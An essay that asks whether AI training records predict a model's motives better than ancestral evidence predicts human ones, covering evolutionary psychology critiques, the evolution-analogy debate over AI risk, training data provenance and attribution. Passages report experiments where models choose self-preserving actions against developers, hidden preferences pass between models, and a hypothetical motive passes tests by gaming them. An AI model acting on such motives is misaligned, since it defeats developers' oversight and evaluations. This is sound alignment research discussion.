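*Evolutionary Psychology as Maladapted Psychology* (Richardson, 2007) concludes that evolutionary psychology lacks the kind of evidence that evolutionary biologists generally expect. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the field lacks independent evidence about selection pressures, the variants that were available, and the size and structure of ancestral populations. Richardson endorses five conditions that the philosopher Robert Brandon set for an ideally complete explanation of an adaptation. In outline, researchers need evidence that selection occurred, an ecological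 reason why some variants did better, evidence that the trait is heritable, information about how populations were divided and mixed, and information about which form of the trait came first.

The gene for sickle-cell anaemia comes close to meeting all five. People with two copies have the disease, while people with one copy resist malaria. Researchers compared populations with and without the gene and looked for environmental conditions that went with it. Buller accepts this case and cites the philosopher Jonathan Kaplan's observation that it works because the trait occurs in only some human populations. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for a motive that all humans share, because no population lacks it.

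Nobody disputes that evolutionary psychologists fall short of Brandon's ideal, but Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, argue that the shortage of information about extinct humans is a "red herring". They draw on the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to fitness, and how it evolved. In their view, evolutionary psychology in the tradition of Tooby and Cosmides tries to answer the question about mechanism. Its assumptions about ancestral life are mostly uncontroversial, such as that there were males and females, animals and plants, allies and threats.

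Like Tooby and Cosmides's reply that certainty is unnecessary, this argument defends using the past to suggest hypotheses, but it gives up much of the claim that knowledge of origins is evidence about motives. Assumptions about the past that everyone accepts are compatible with many mechanisms, so choosing among those mechanisms depends almost entirely on experiments.

### Smith's matching problem

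Smith's (2019) argument in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* would apply even if researchers knew the ancestral pressures. To explain a present mechanism by evolution is, on her account, to claim that selection favoured an ancestral mechanism for some effect and that people today have inherited it. For this to be true, the present mechanism must correspond to the one that selection favoured, descend from it, and have kept the same function. She calls the task of showing this "the matching problem" and concludes that evolutionary psychology, as currently understood, is impossible.

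A resemblance between ancient and modern minds would not show that people inherited a specific mechanism. Smith points out in *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), a summary of her argument, that similar childhood experiences could organise ancient and modern brains alike without any such inheritance. Researchers also cannot infer the ancestral mechanism from the ancestral problem, because not every mental structure is an adaptation, evolutionary stories are easy to invent, and a task such as avoiding predators can be treated as one problem or many (the grain problem).

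She then asks how researchers could identify an ancient behaviour as the same kind as a modern one. If they match behaviours by effect, they learn nothing about causes, since different mechanisms can have the same effect. If they match them by evolved function, they assume the evolutionary explanation they set out to prove. If they match them by the mechanism that causes them, their argument is circular, because they can identify the mechanism only from the behaviour.

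This last step is open to challenge, since behaviour is not always the only way to identify a motive. In the experiments on mice and sugar, Buchanan and colleagues distinguished two drives by silencing particular cells, and such cells can in principle be compared across species. This technique cannot currently be used to study most human motives. Hagen notes that a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 50,000 neurons and 200 million connections, and that the best brain imaging when he wrote could barely detect whether such a volume had become more or less active. Smith's circle is therefore a limit of present methods for studying humans, and better instruments could reduce it.

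Descent can also be traced when populations separated at different times. Hagen describes research by Richard Coss on ground squirrels, some of which live where rattlesnakes have disappeared. The squirrels keep their bodily and behavioural defences against the snakes for very long periods, but the defences deteriorate more the longer a population has lived without snakes. The ancestral function of these defences is known, and their rate of decay fits the loss of that function. Smith would answer that the squirrels support her point, since human psychology lacks such comparisons. Her argument is about humans, and it rests on the claims that experiments on us are usually unethical or impossible, that we have no close living relatives, and that minds leave no unambiguous remains.

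Smith writes that evolutionary psychologists claim to explain contemporary behaviour. Nettle and Scott-Phillips object that evolutionary psychologists claim to explain mechanisms, which produce different behaviour in different surroundings. The correction is fair, but it does not solve the matching problem, because Smith's three conditions concern mechanisms.

### What tests on living people add

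Tests on living people can refute a hypothesis based on a plausible account of the past. Nettle and Scott-Phillips discuss the simple evolutionary account of obesity, in which people have an unregulated appetite for sweet and fatty food because such food was once scarce. But physiologists have known for decades that the body regulates sugar intake. The account also fails to explain why obesity in Western countries mainly affects poor people, especially poor women, when the rich can eat whatever they like. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer a mechanism that responds to how plentiful and predictable food is. Scarcity was probably real, but researchers inferred the wrong mechanism from it until they studied how people eat today.

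A confirmed prediction can also fit more than one explanation. David Buss proposed that men's jealousy evolved to detect sexual infidelity, which could lead a man to raise another man's child, and that women's jealousy evolved to detect emotional attachment to a rival, which could lead a woman's partner to withdraw his support. As he predicted, more men than women say that sexual infidelity would upset them more than emotional infidelity. Buller suggests that both sexes have the same mechanism, which responds to any threat to the relationship, and differ only in their beliefs. Many people of both sexes believe that men are more likely than women to have sex without emotional involvement, so a woman's sexual infidelity seems a greater threat to the relationship than a man's.

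Two findings favour Buller's account. The share of homosexual men who call sexual infidelity the more upsetting kind is even smaller than the share of heterosexual women who do, and homosexual men are also less likely to believe that it threatens a relationship. Only about a quarter of German men find sexual infidelity more upsetting, and Buss and his colleagues had described German attitudes to extramarital sex as more relaxed than American ones. These findings are hard to explain by sex alone, though an evolved sex difference whose strength depends on culture could explain the second. Both sides accept that uncertain paternity, the selection pressure in Buss's account, existed in ancestral environments. It is as secure as any fact about the past, but knowing the pressure can still leave the mechanism undecided.

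Comparisons with foragers and other species narrow down what ancestral conditions could have been. A condition found in every known foraging society and in other apes was very probably present in ancestral life too. Where foragers differ, as in how strictly they rank people, comparison gives at most a range of possibilities.

### Selection in ancient DNA

Ancient DNA avoids much of the problem of decay, because a dated skeleton preserves genes from the time in question. Geneticists extract DNA from bones and teeth and track how common a genetic variant was over thousands of years. If its frequency rises or falls more consistently than chance and migration can explain, selection probably acted on the variant.

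In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues posted a preprint that applied this method to 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. They reported 347 places in the genome with a probability of selection above 99 per cent. The frequency of the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from about 0 to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years. The frequency of a variant of the gene TYK2 that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 2 to about 9 per cent between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent.

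A standard estimate of the strength of selection divides the change in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the variant's frequency, by the number of generations. For the rise of the TYK2 variant this gives 1.58 / 125, an advantage of about 1.3 per cent a generation. The later fall gives a disadvantage of about 0.8 per cent. A geneticist studying only living people would find the variant at 3 per cent, close to where it began, and might miss the rise and fall.

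These data are better evidence that selection occurred than of what caused it. The coeliac variant must have brought some benefit as it spread, perhaps protection from an infection, but its frequency does not show what the benefit was. Causes are even harder to identify for mental traits. The preprint also found selection for combinations of variants that are associated today with a lower risk of schizophrenia and with more years of schooling. Akbari and colleagues caution that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what the variants did for people in the past.

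The method also covers only 14,000 years, or about 700 generations, which is 1.4 per cent of the 50,000 generations that Tooby and Cosmides consider relevant. Ancient DNA is most informative about the period that they think mattered least for complex motives, but this is the right period for judging the critics' claim that selection continued after farming began.

### Grading the pressures

Researchers can best recover a selection pressure when the condition behind it hardly changed or left traces that do not depend on behaviour. For three pressures, the table grades whether researchers can establish that the condition existed and how much weight it had in the composite.

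| Recoverable? | Example | What researchers can establish | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | The unequal cost of pregnancy to women and men | It existed in every generation, and its minimum cost in time and energy is measurable today | How much support women received from others |
| Partly | Death in childhood | Rates were far higher than in rich countries now | How rates varied, and how far a parent's choices affected them |
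| Not at all, at present | The benefit of slightly better speech to the first speakers | Language exists in all human populations | Who gained from it, in what situations and by how much |

Pregnancy has its grade because the relevant biology has stayed the same, while malaria is in the same row because its effect is visible in the differences between living populations.

Skeletons and records of foraging peoples can show that many children died, but predicting parents' motives also requires knowing whether extra care would have saved a sick child, which the death rate alone does not show. Selection should have favoured parents who did more for their weakest children if extra care usually saved them, and parents who did more for their strongest if it rarely did.

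Every source of evidence about the origin of language fails, because no other living species has language, every human population has it, and speech leaves no fossils. Buller observes that there are several theories of why language evolved but no suggestions about how to use evidence to decide among them. Psychologists can still study how children learn to speak and how adults use speech, but they don't know what advantage made language spread.

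## What an AI training record contains, and the argument built on it

Little evidence bears on the origin of a trait like language because nobody kept records while the human mind evolved. AI developers can record a model's training as it happens, and they decide much of what that training will be. Several writers conclude that an AI's motives should therefore be easier to predict than evolved motives were, a view they developed in a dispute over whether human evolution is a warning about AI.

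### The warning from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI built with present methods to kill everyone, uses evolution as his main example of a process that selects for one thing and produces a desire for another. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, but people want sex, sugar and company, and many use contraception. He also cites ice cream, which people like more than the foods that shaped their tastes because no ancestral food combined so much sugar, salt and fat.

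In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, his co-author Nate Soares separates two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict".

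### Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison is wrong about what evolution trained. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, divides every learner into three levels. The top level is the instructions that fix how learning works, which are the genome in humans and the training code in AI. The middle level is what the learner has learned, stored in the brain's connections or the network's weights. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to a situation. Natural selection changes the top level, the genome, which almost nothing a person learns enters, while gradient descent directly changes the middle level, the weights.

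On this view, ancestral and modern people are separate learners with similar instructions, each trained from scratch on different experience, rather than one trained system in two environments. People inherited a reward system that responds to sugar and fat, so eating ice cream today makes a person more inclined to seek it. The only lesson Pope sees here for a single training run is that a learner tends to repeat what earned it reward, so developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He concedes that this is hard, because developers often use learned reward functions "whose exact contours are unknown to their creators".

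Pope also explains why people do not care about genetic fitness as such. Ancestral humans had no concept of it, so selection could not favour those who valued it. But he expects an AI to have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

If Pope is right, ancestral conditions explain the human reward system, while a person's own life explains particular motives such as a taste for ice cream. Evolutionary psychologists could accept much of this, since they claim to explain mechanisms rather than particular behaviour. Both histories are largely unrecorded in humans, but an AI developer could have records of their counterparts, the training code and training data.

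### The case that AI is easier

Other writers emphasise the developer's control more. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and which behaviour to favour. The essay notes that human brains can reward cruelty, lying and theft, and that nobody can directly change this, whereas developers have "complete control over the reward function". In the discussion of his own essay, Pope also pointed out that people choose an AI's training data and the reward for each action, and that evolution could do neither.

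In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the optimist makes a similar argument in the language of evolutionary psychology. Evolution selected only for the spread of genes, so the solution it found depended on many accidents of the human environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA). Developers can specify billions of expected outputs, so the optimist concludes that they can easily "micromanage" the finest details of an AI's EEA.

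Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the strongest claim about prediction in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who say that the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They compare evolution to a program that trains other programs. It may be hard to predict what the inner programs will do from the outer program's objective, but that is little evidence that a network is hard to predict from the data and objective that trained it directly. For example, we can predict that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

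The example concerns an opinion that a community teaches openly. The kibbutz children are a harder case. If Tooby and Cosmides are right about them, a reader could not have predicted their later lack of interest in one another from a complete diary of the nursery without also knowing how the children's minds responded to a shared childhood.

### Replies in defence of the analogy

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers a companion essay in which Pope rejected evolution as evidence about sudden jumps in AI abilities. It argues that people would have been somewhat reassured if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, so the opposite outcome must also be some evidence. The reply then considers Pope's point that each human is a freshly trained learner. If so, what a system ends up wanting depends heavily on the details of its data, its training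 conditions and its abilities at the time, and developers change all of these from one model to the next. This makes training records more valuable, but it also makes one model's record a weaker guide to its successor.

A commenter on Pope's essay objects that an AI may later, in use, discover a bad action that never came up in training. Developers would have neither rewarded nor punished that action, so even a perfect list of rewards would not include it.

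The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* cites breeding programmes that went wrong. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist replies that such results surprise only people who have not thought carefully about the selection pressure they are applying. Both can be right, because even breeders with a record of every hen and every egg would have had to work out that bullying raises a hen's egg count relative to her neighbours.

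Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, says the most important known difference is that gradient descent can take in many more patterns. But they think both processes blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour fits. They could therefore grant that a developer has a flawless training record and still deny that anyone could predict a motive from it.

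### Four premises

Control over training does not by itself give knowledge of the result. To infer a motive from the record of a training run, a developer needs four premises:

1. The record is complete, so that nothing that shaped the model is missing from it.
2. People can read the record and understand what is in it.
3. The reward in the record is the pressure that training actually applied.
4. The record fixes the motive, so that a model with this history could hardly have ended up with a different one.

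If the record is complete, readable and accurate about the reward, we know the history H. The last premise is that U(M | H, T), the uncertainty left once we know the history, is close to zero.

None of these writers defends all four. Pope's remark about learned reward functions gives reason to doubt that developers understand the pressure they apply. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* warns that a model can understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. Barnett and colleagues come closest to claiming that the record fixes the motive, but they assert only a "much closer and more predictable" relationship between data and behaviour. Both sides have mostly disputed that claim and have paid little attention to whether a complete record exists.

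### What a developer can store

A developer can record most of a training run at little cost. For pretraining, the record can include every document with its web address and collection date, the filters that removed other documents, and each source's share of the mixture. It can also include the order of the batches, the step size and other settings, the software version, and the random seed.

A complete record of reinforcement learning would need every prompt, every answer, the score for each answer, and the reward model or rule that produced the scores. If one process writes answers while another updates the weights, as with Olmo 3, the developer also has to record which version of the model wrote each answer. If the model uses live websites during training, the developer has to save what those sites returned, since they may change later.

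At four bytes each, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage come to about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Saving a model's weights after every training step would take much more space. The largest model in Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has about 12 billion weights, or roughly 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. It trained for 143,000 steps, so a copy after every step would have needed about 3,400 terabytes. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, about 3.7 terabytes in total. In principle, someone with a full checkpoint, the data order and the settings can recompute the steps between checkpoints.

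### Open projects and closed companies

Four open projects have published unusually full records.

| Project | What anyone can inspect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | Models of eight sizes, with the same text in the same order and 154 checkpoints each | No post-training |
| DataDecide (Allen Institute for AI and partners, 2025) | 1,050 models, from 25 data mixtures, 14 sizes and 3 seeds | At most 1 billion weights, and no post-training |
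| Marin (led from Stanford University, 2025) | Plans, code and logs of experiments, including failed ones | Relies on web text that others collected |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Data, code and checkpoints from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Some training answers came from other companies' models |

Researchers can use Pythia to see how a model changes with size while the data stay fixed, and DataDecide to see how it changes with the data. Marin's researchers also document their decisions by posting a plan publicly before an experiment and leaving the logs up afterwards. They changed the data mixture several times while training their first model with 8 billion weights, which a description of the final mixture alone would not show.

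Outsiders know far less about the most capable commercial models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its 2023 technical report on the model. Developers of closed models commonly name broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material, users' conversations and text from other models. A company's staff may have much more detailed records, but nobody outside can check how much they kept.

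### What goes missing

Some training data has been deleted. Documents from a lawsuit by authors showed in 2024 that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it used to train GPT-3, and that the employees who assembled them had left the company. Open projects can lose access to data too. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a public collection of text that included nearly 200,000 books. After a Danish anti-piracy group complained in 2023, the host took the books down, so repeating Pythia's training exactly now requires someone's private copy.

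A developer can also have every document without knowing where each one came from. Websites copy one another, and software that removes duplicates may keep a copy and drop the original, so the stored address is not always that of the source. Fine-tuning datasets lose information as people repackage them. The Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 of these datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them.

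Identical text has the same effect on a model's weights whoever wrote it, but knowing who wrote it can help people predict that effect. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to favour owls too, and the effect largely depended on both having started from the same base model. A person reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls, so the useful clue was which model had written them.

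When a model is trained on answers written by earlier models, the training of those earlier models becomes part of its history. Some of the answers used in Olmo 3's post-training came from Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone can read those answers, but Alibaba has not published the data behind the models that wrote them.

The record of a single training run also leaves out the runs that the developer discarded. One analogy between evolution and AI compares AI research as a whole to natural selection, because researchers try many designs and keep those that do well. It compares one training run to a single lifetime. On this analogy, the discarded runs are part of the selection pressure.

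Suppose that one training run in ten produces a model with motive B and the rest produce models with motive A. Suppose also that models with motive B always pass the developer's tests, perhaps because they want to do well on tests, while models with motive A pass half the time. If the developer discards every model that fails, about 18 per cent of the released models have motive B, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18. Someone who had only a released model's training files, and knew how often such training leads to B, would put the chance at 10 per cent. They would need to know about the tests and the discarded models to correct that estimate.

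### What the law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers have to describe public datasets, licensed data, scraped web pages, users' data and text generated by models. For scraped data, they list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount collected, while smaller firms list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. They report the amount of text only in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would include both Pythia's 300 billion tokens and the 5.9 trillion of Olmo 3's main stage. The template does not require developers to disclose the documents themselves, their order or any reward scores.

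The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce it from August 2026.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

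These rules help copyright holders and consumers more than people who study motives. For studying motives, the most useful disclosure is about synthetic data, particularly where a European summary names the model that produced it.

### Who has a complete record

The public training records that come closest to complete are for small models that were only pretrained, such as those in DataDecide. These records can show how data affect a model, but the disputed predictions about motives mostly concern reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 has the best public record that includes reinforcement learning, but that record is incomplete where other companies' models supplied answers used in training.

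For the most capable models, only the developer's staff could have a full training record, and only if they had saved the failed runs and the reasons for their decisions along with the data. If they trained a model on another company's output, the full record would also include that company's files, which they are unlikely to have.

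## Which recorded data actually shaped the model

A developer with a complete record knows every document and scored answer used in training, but some of these changed the model much more than others. The effective training distribution is the training data weighted by how much each part changed the model. The environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) similarly weights past conditions by their frequency and their effect on reproduction. A document that the model could already predict word for word has almost no weight in the effective training distribution, just as a hazard that nobody met has no weight in the EEA.

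### How often the model sees a document

Developers choose what share of the training text comes from each source. If a run uses 1 trillion tokens and takes 5 per cent of them from a collection of 10 billion, it goes through that collection five times. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI. For one model, they removed the 9.3 per cent of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as about AI and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. That model's main training stage used 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique.

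Repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Memory Dial* (2026) sorted sequences from a training corpus by how common they were and found that models memorised the common ones more readily. Common sequences are also easier to predict without memorising them, so the measure may overstate the difference.

The effect of repetition also depends on how much other text there is. *Forking* (2026) trained a model with a built-in table of three-token sequences for three passes over the same text. It measured overfitting, which is how much better a model predicts its training text than new text. As the corpus grew from 6 million to 994 million tokens, overfitting after the second and third passes fell more than tenfold. This result comes from one random seed and an unusual design, but it suggests that repetition matters most in post-training, where developers often go over small datasets many times.

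### Each step depends on the model at that step

In the simplest form of gradient descent, the total change in the weights is the sum of all the steps:

final weights − initial weights = −(sum over all steps of step size × gradient at that step)

Training changes the weights by θ_T − θ_0 = −Σ_t η_t ∇ℓ(θ_t, B_t), where θ_t is the weights before step t, η_t the step size, B_t the batch and ℓ the prediction error. Each gradient depends on θ_t, so nobody can work out a document's effect from the document alone.

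The gradient is small when the model already predicts well. For each token, the calculation starts from an error signal of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A token with p = 0.99 produces a signal of 0.01, which is 90 times smaller than the 0.9 produced by a token with p = 0.1.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated the effects of individual stretches of text in 18 training runs of Pythia and a related model family. They define a training step's contribution as how much it reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the fifth of the text that was hardest to predict accounted for about 25 per cent of the contribution in the middle of training, and the easiest fifth accounted for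 about 15 per cent. Near the end, 8 to 10 per cent of the text moved the weights away from their final values. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later.

Later steps can undo an early change. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use an approximation in which each later step multiplies what is left of the change by a factor that depends on the later text. If each later step on similar text cancels 1 per cent of the change, 37 per cent remains after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. What a lineage retains of an ancestral trait decays by the same kind of formula. If no later text resembles the early document, the factor stays close to 1 and the change lasts. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing, which keeps its influence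 only if few others on the subject follow it. Two copies of one document can therefore have different effects, but older methods that use only the final model give both the same score.

The same training example can help a model at one stage of learning and harm it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made it worse on sparrows once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. They confirmed this by retraining the network without "dog". In language models, they also found sudden changes in influence that coincided with known stages of learning, but they did not confirm the causal effect there by retraining.

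Researchers get different answers about when in training data matters most. Wang and colleagues, using a Pythia model trained on 1 per cent of its usual corpus, found that influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long middle period and rising towards the end. Selecting better batches only at the start, for less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout. Nishida and colleagues found that the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Their runs were much longer, and they measured movement towards the final weights, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the final model's error on held-out text.

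### Experiments on mixture and order

Tice and colleagues tested how the mixture affected something close to a motive. They asked each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of which served an AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. On the main set of questions, the unmodified model chose this misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 9 per cent after training with about 1 per cent of added documents in which AI systems behave well, 51 per cent with added documents about badly behaved AI, and 31 per cent with text about AI removed. The documents about good behaviour also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

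Random answers would give 50 per cent, so the unmodified model may have had no settled disposition. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds. Still, a fall of 36 percentage points is a large effect for 1 per cent of the text.

The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. After post-training, the model that had read the good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time. A model that read a tenth as much of this material, only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, did so 15.2 per cent of the time, even though these documents made up less than 0.1 per cent of all the tokens it had read. Unexpectedly, the model that had read documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure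 may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models with 1.7 billion weights began to receive safety data, meaning text that explains why harmful content is harmful or shows an assistant refusing dangerous requests. Some models received it from the start of a 600-billion-token run, some after 20 or 60 per cent of the run, and some never. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest before post-training, although they had seen less safety data than the models that had it from the start. With a generation method that drops continuations the model predicts to be harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. Starting later also meant seeing less safety data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing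 and amount, but amount alone doesn't explain the results.

Experiments that change only the order of the training data give mixed results. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that a model did better when trained on a selected set of texts in order of difficulty than when trained on them shuffled. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the order affected training stability less in larger models. Neither experiment measured motives. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) comes closer, because it examines how one model passes a hidden preference to another, as in the experiment with owls and number sequences. In Pythia models, the preference passed on more strongly between copies of one model than between models that had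 the same initial weights but were trained on the data in different orders.

### How reinforcement learning weights each answer

In reinforcement learning, the scores themselves determine how much each part of the record counts. An episode is one attempt by the model together with its score. The basic method, called policy gradient, makes each output more or less likely in proportion to its score minus a baseline, which is a reference value such as a recent average score:

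change in weights = step size × sum over episodes of (score − baseline) × gradient of the output's log-probability

The parameter update is Δθ = η Σ_i (R_i − b) ∇ log π(a_i), where R_i is the score of episode i, b is the baseline and π(a_i) is the probability the model gave to its output in that episode.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 episodes. It shows behaviour A in 950 of them, each scoring 0.5, and behaviour B in 50, each scoring 0.9. The baseline is 0.5, the average score in earlier batches. If each episode is weighted by its score minus the baseline, the A episodes contribute 950 × 0 = 0 and the B episodes contribute 50 × 0.4 = 20. So only 5 per cent of the episodes shaped the model, and someone reading episodes at random would see A 19 times out of 20.

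The baseline changes this division of credit but not the total effect. In a simplified model with one adjustable number, the log-odds of B against A, and a 5 per cent probability of B, each unit of score above the baseline raises that number by 0.95 in a B episode and lowers it by 0.05 in an A episode. The table leaves out the step size.

| Baseline | Effect of 950 A episodes | Effect of 50 B episodes | Total change towards B |
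|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (earlier average) | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.52 (average of this batch) | 0.95 | 18.05 | 19 |
| 0 (no baseline) | −23.75 | 42.75 | 19 |

A developer can therefore compute the total exactly but can still choose which episodes to credit. The total is 1,000 × p × (1 − p) × 0.4, where p is the probability of B and 0.4 is the gap between the two scores. If B rises to 99 per cent of episodes, the total falls to about 4. Nearly every new episode then shows B, but the episodes that made it common are from much earlier. In the simplest model of natural selection, the frequency p of a gene also changes by the gene's advantage times p(1 − p) each generation.

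### Behaviour the model never tried

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own data, so training never selects directly for or against a behaviour that the model never tries, whatever score that behaviour would have earned. If a behaviour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each episode and the run has 10,000 episodes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never appears in the record.

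Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries, just as natural selection can only act on mutations that occur. But mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a language model's attempts reflect its pretraining, so the pretraining text partly determines what reinforcement learning can select. Developers can also add examples of a rare behaviour to the fine-tuning data, which makes the model more likely to try it. And because all behaviours depend on the same weights, rewarding one can change another that the model never tried, much as evolution produces by-products.

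Self-generated data also makes it harder to work out what one episode did, because each episode changes the model and, through it, later episodes (Rege 2026, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*). To measure an episode's effect, a researcher can remove its update and either keep the later episodes fixed or let the model generate new ones.

An example based on the learning rule in Rege's paper shows the difference. A learner chooses between two slot machines that always pay, starting with a probability of 0.5 for each. After each payment, the log-odds of the chosen machine rise by 0.5 divided by the probability the learner had given it. If the learner picks the left machine twice, its probability of choosing left rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and then to 0.84. If we delete the first update but keep the recorded second choice, the final probability is 0.73, so the first episode seems to have added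 0.11. If we instead let the learner make its second choice afresh, the expected final probability is 0.70 with the first update and 0.50 without it, so by this measure the first episode added 0.20.

Rege also gives a case in which the two methods disagree about whether an episode made a behaviour more or less likely, and proves that the second measure cannot, in general, be calculated from the fixed record. The record is enough when the learner affects later data only through choices with known probabilities and those choices were varied enough. Otherwise, a developer has to rerun the learner from that episode.

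### Fitness as a measure of strength

Since the score only scales the size of each update, the total reward in a run does not show which behaviour training favoured. The writer Kaj Sotala makes a similar point about evolution: fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what is selected. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths. All the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each parent passes on 100 gene copies, the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies for every one that existed before, and the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but the breeder selected for colour. On trees blackened by soot, birds would eat more of the pale moths, and the dark gene would have the higher fitness.

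*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness. Tooby and Cosmides warn that because feedback makes evolution look like a search for a goal, people mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's goal.

One reply to Sotala is that selection does not pick traits at random. Where birds hunt moths, pale moths do better in some places and dark ones in others, because camouflaged moths are more likely to survive and breed. That is true, but it doesn't show which trait selection favoured at a given time, which we need to know to infer a motive.

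Sotala concludes that an AI trained on one constant criterion should keep to it more reliably than people keep to reproduction. However, a constant criterion can favour different behaviour at different stages of training. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may win early games with a trick that stops working once its opponents improve. Sotala answers that the reward still favours winning positions. But the record of wins would not show when the trick was working, or whether the program kept a preference for it.

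### Where the comparison with the EEA breaks down

Selection acts on a population, and the EEA combines the experience of many ancestors who met the same hazards in different years and in different orders. A training run changes one set of weights, and the model meets its data in one order. The closest thing to a population is the range of answers the model gives to the same prompt, but an update based on any one answer changes the model that produces them all. On Hagen's account, the EEA also includes hazards against which no defence ever arose, whereas the effective training distribution includes only data that changed the model.

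Developers have the advantage of being able to calculate the effect of each piece of data. A version of Buller's objection that selection pressures depend on the ancestral mind applies to training, because each gradient depends on the model's state, but developers can save that state in checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues made their estimates from public checkpoints without any retraining. They checked these estimates against an exact calculation on a model with 70 million weights. The correlation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the estimates were least reliable when the model was changing fastest.

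Even their exact calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which carry information over from earlier batches. One document's effect on a step therefore depends partly on earlier documents. According to Wang and colleagues, storing a separate gradient for every document would take as much space as millions of copies of the model. These are much smaller difficulties than guessing how often people met snakes two million years ago.

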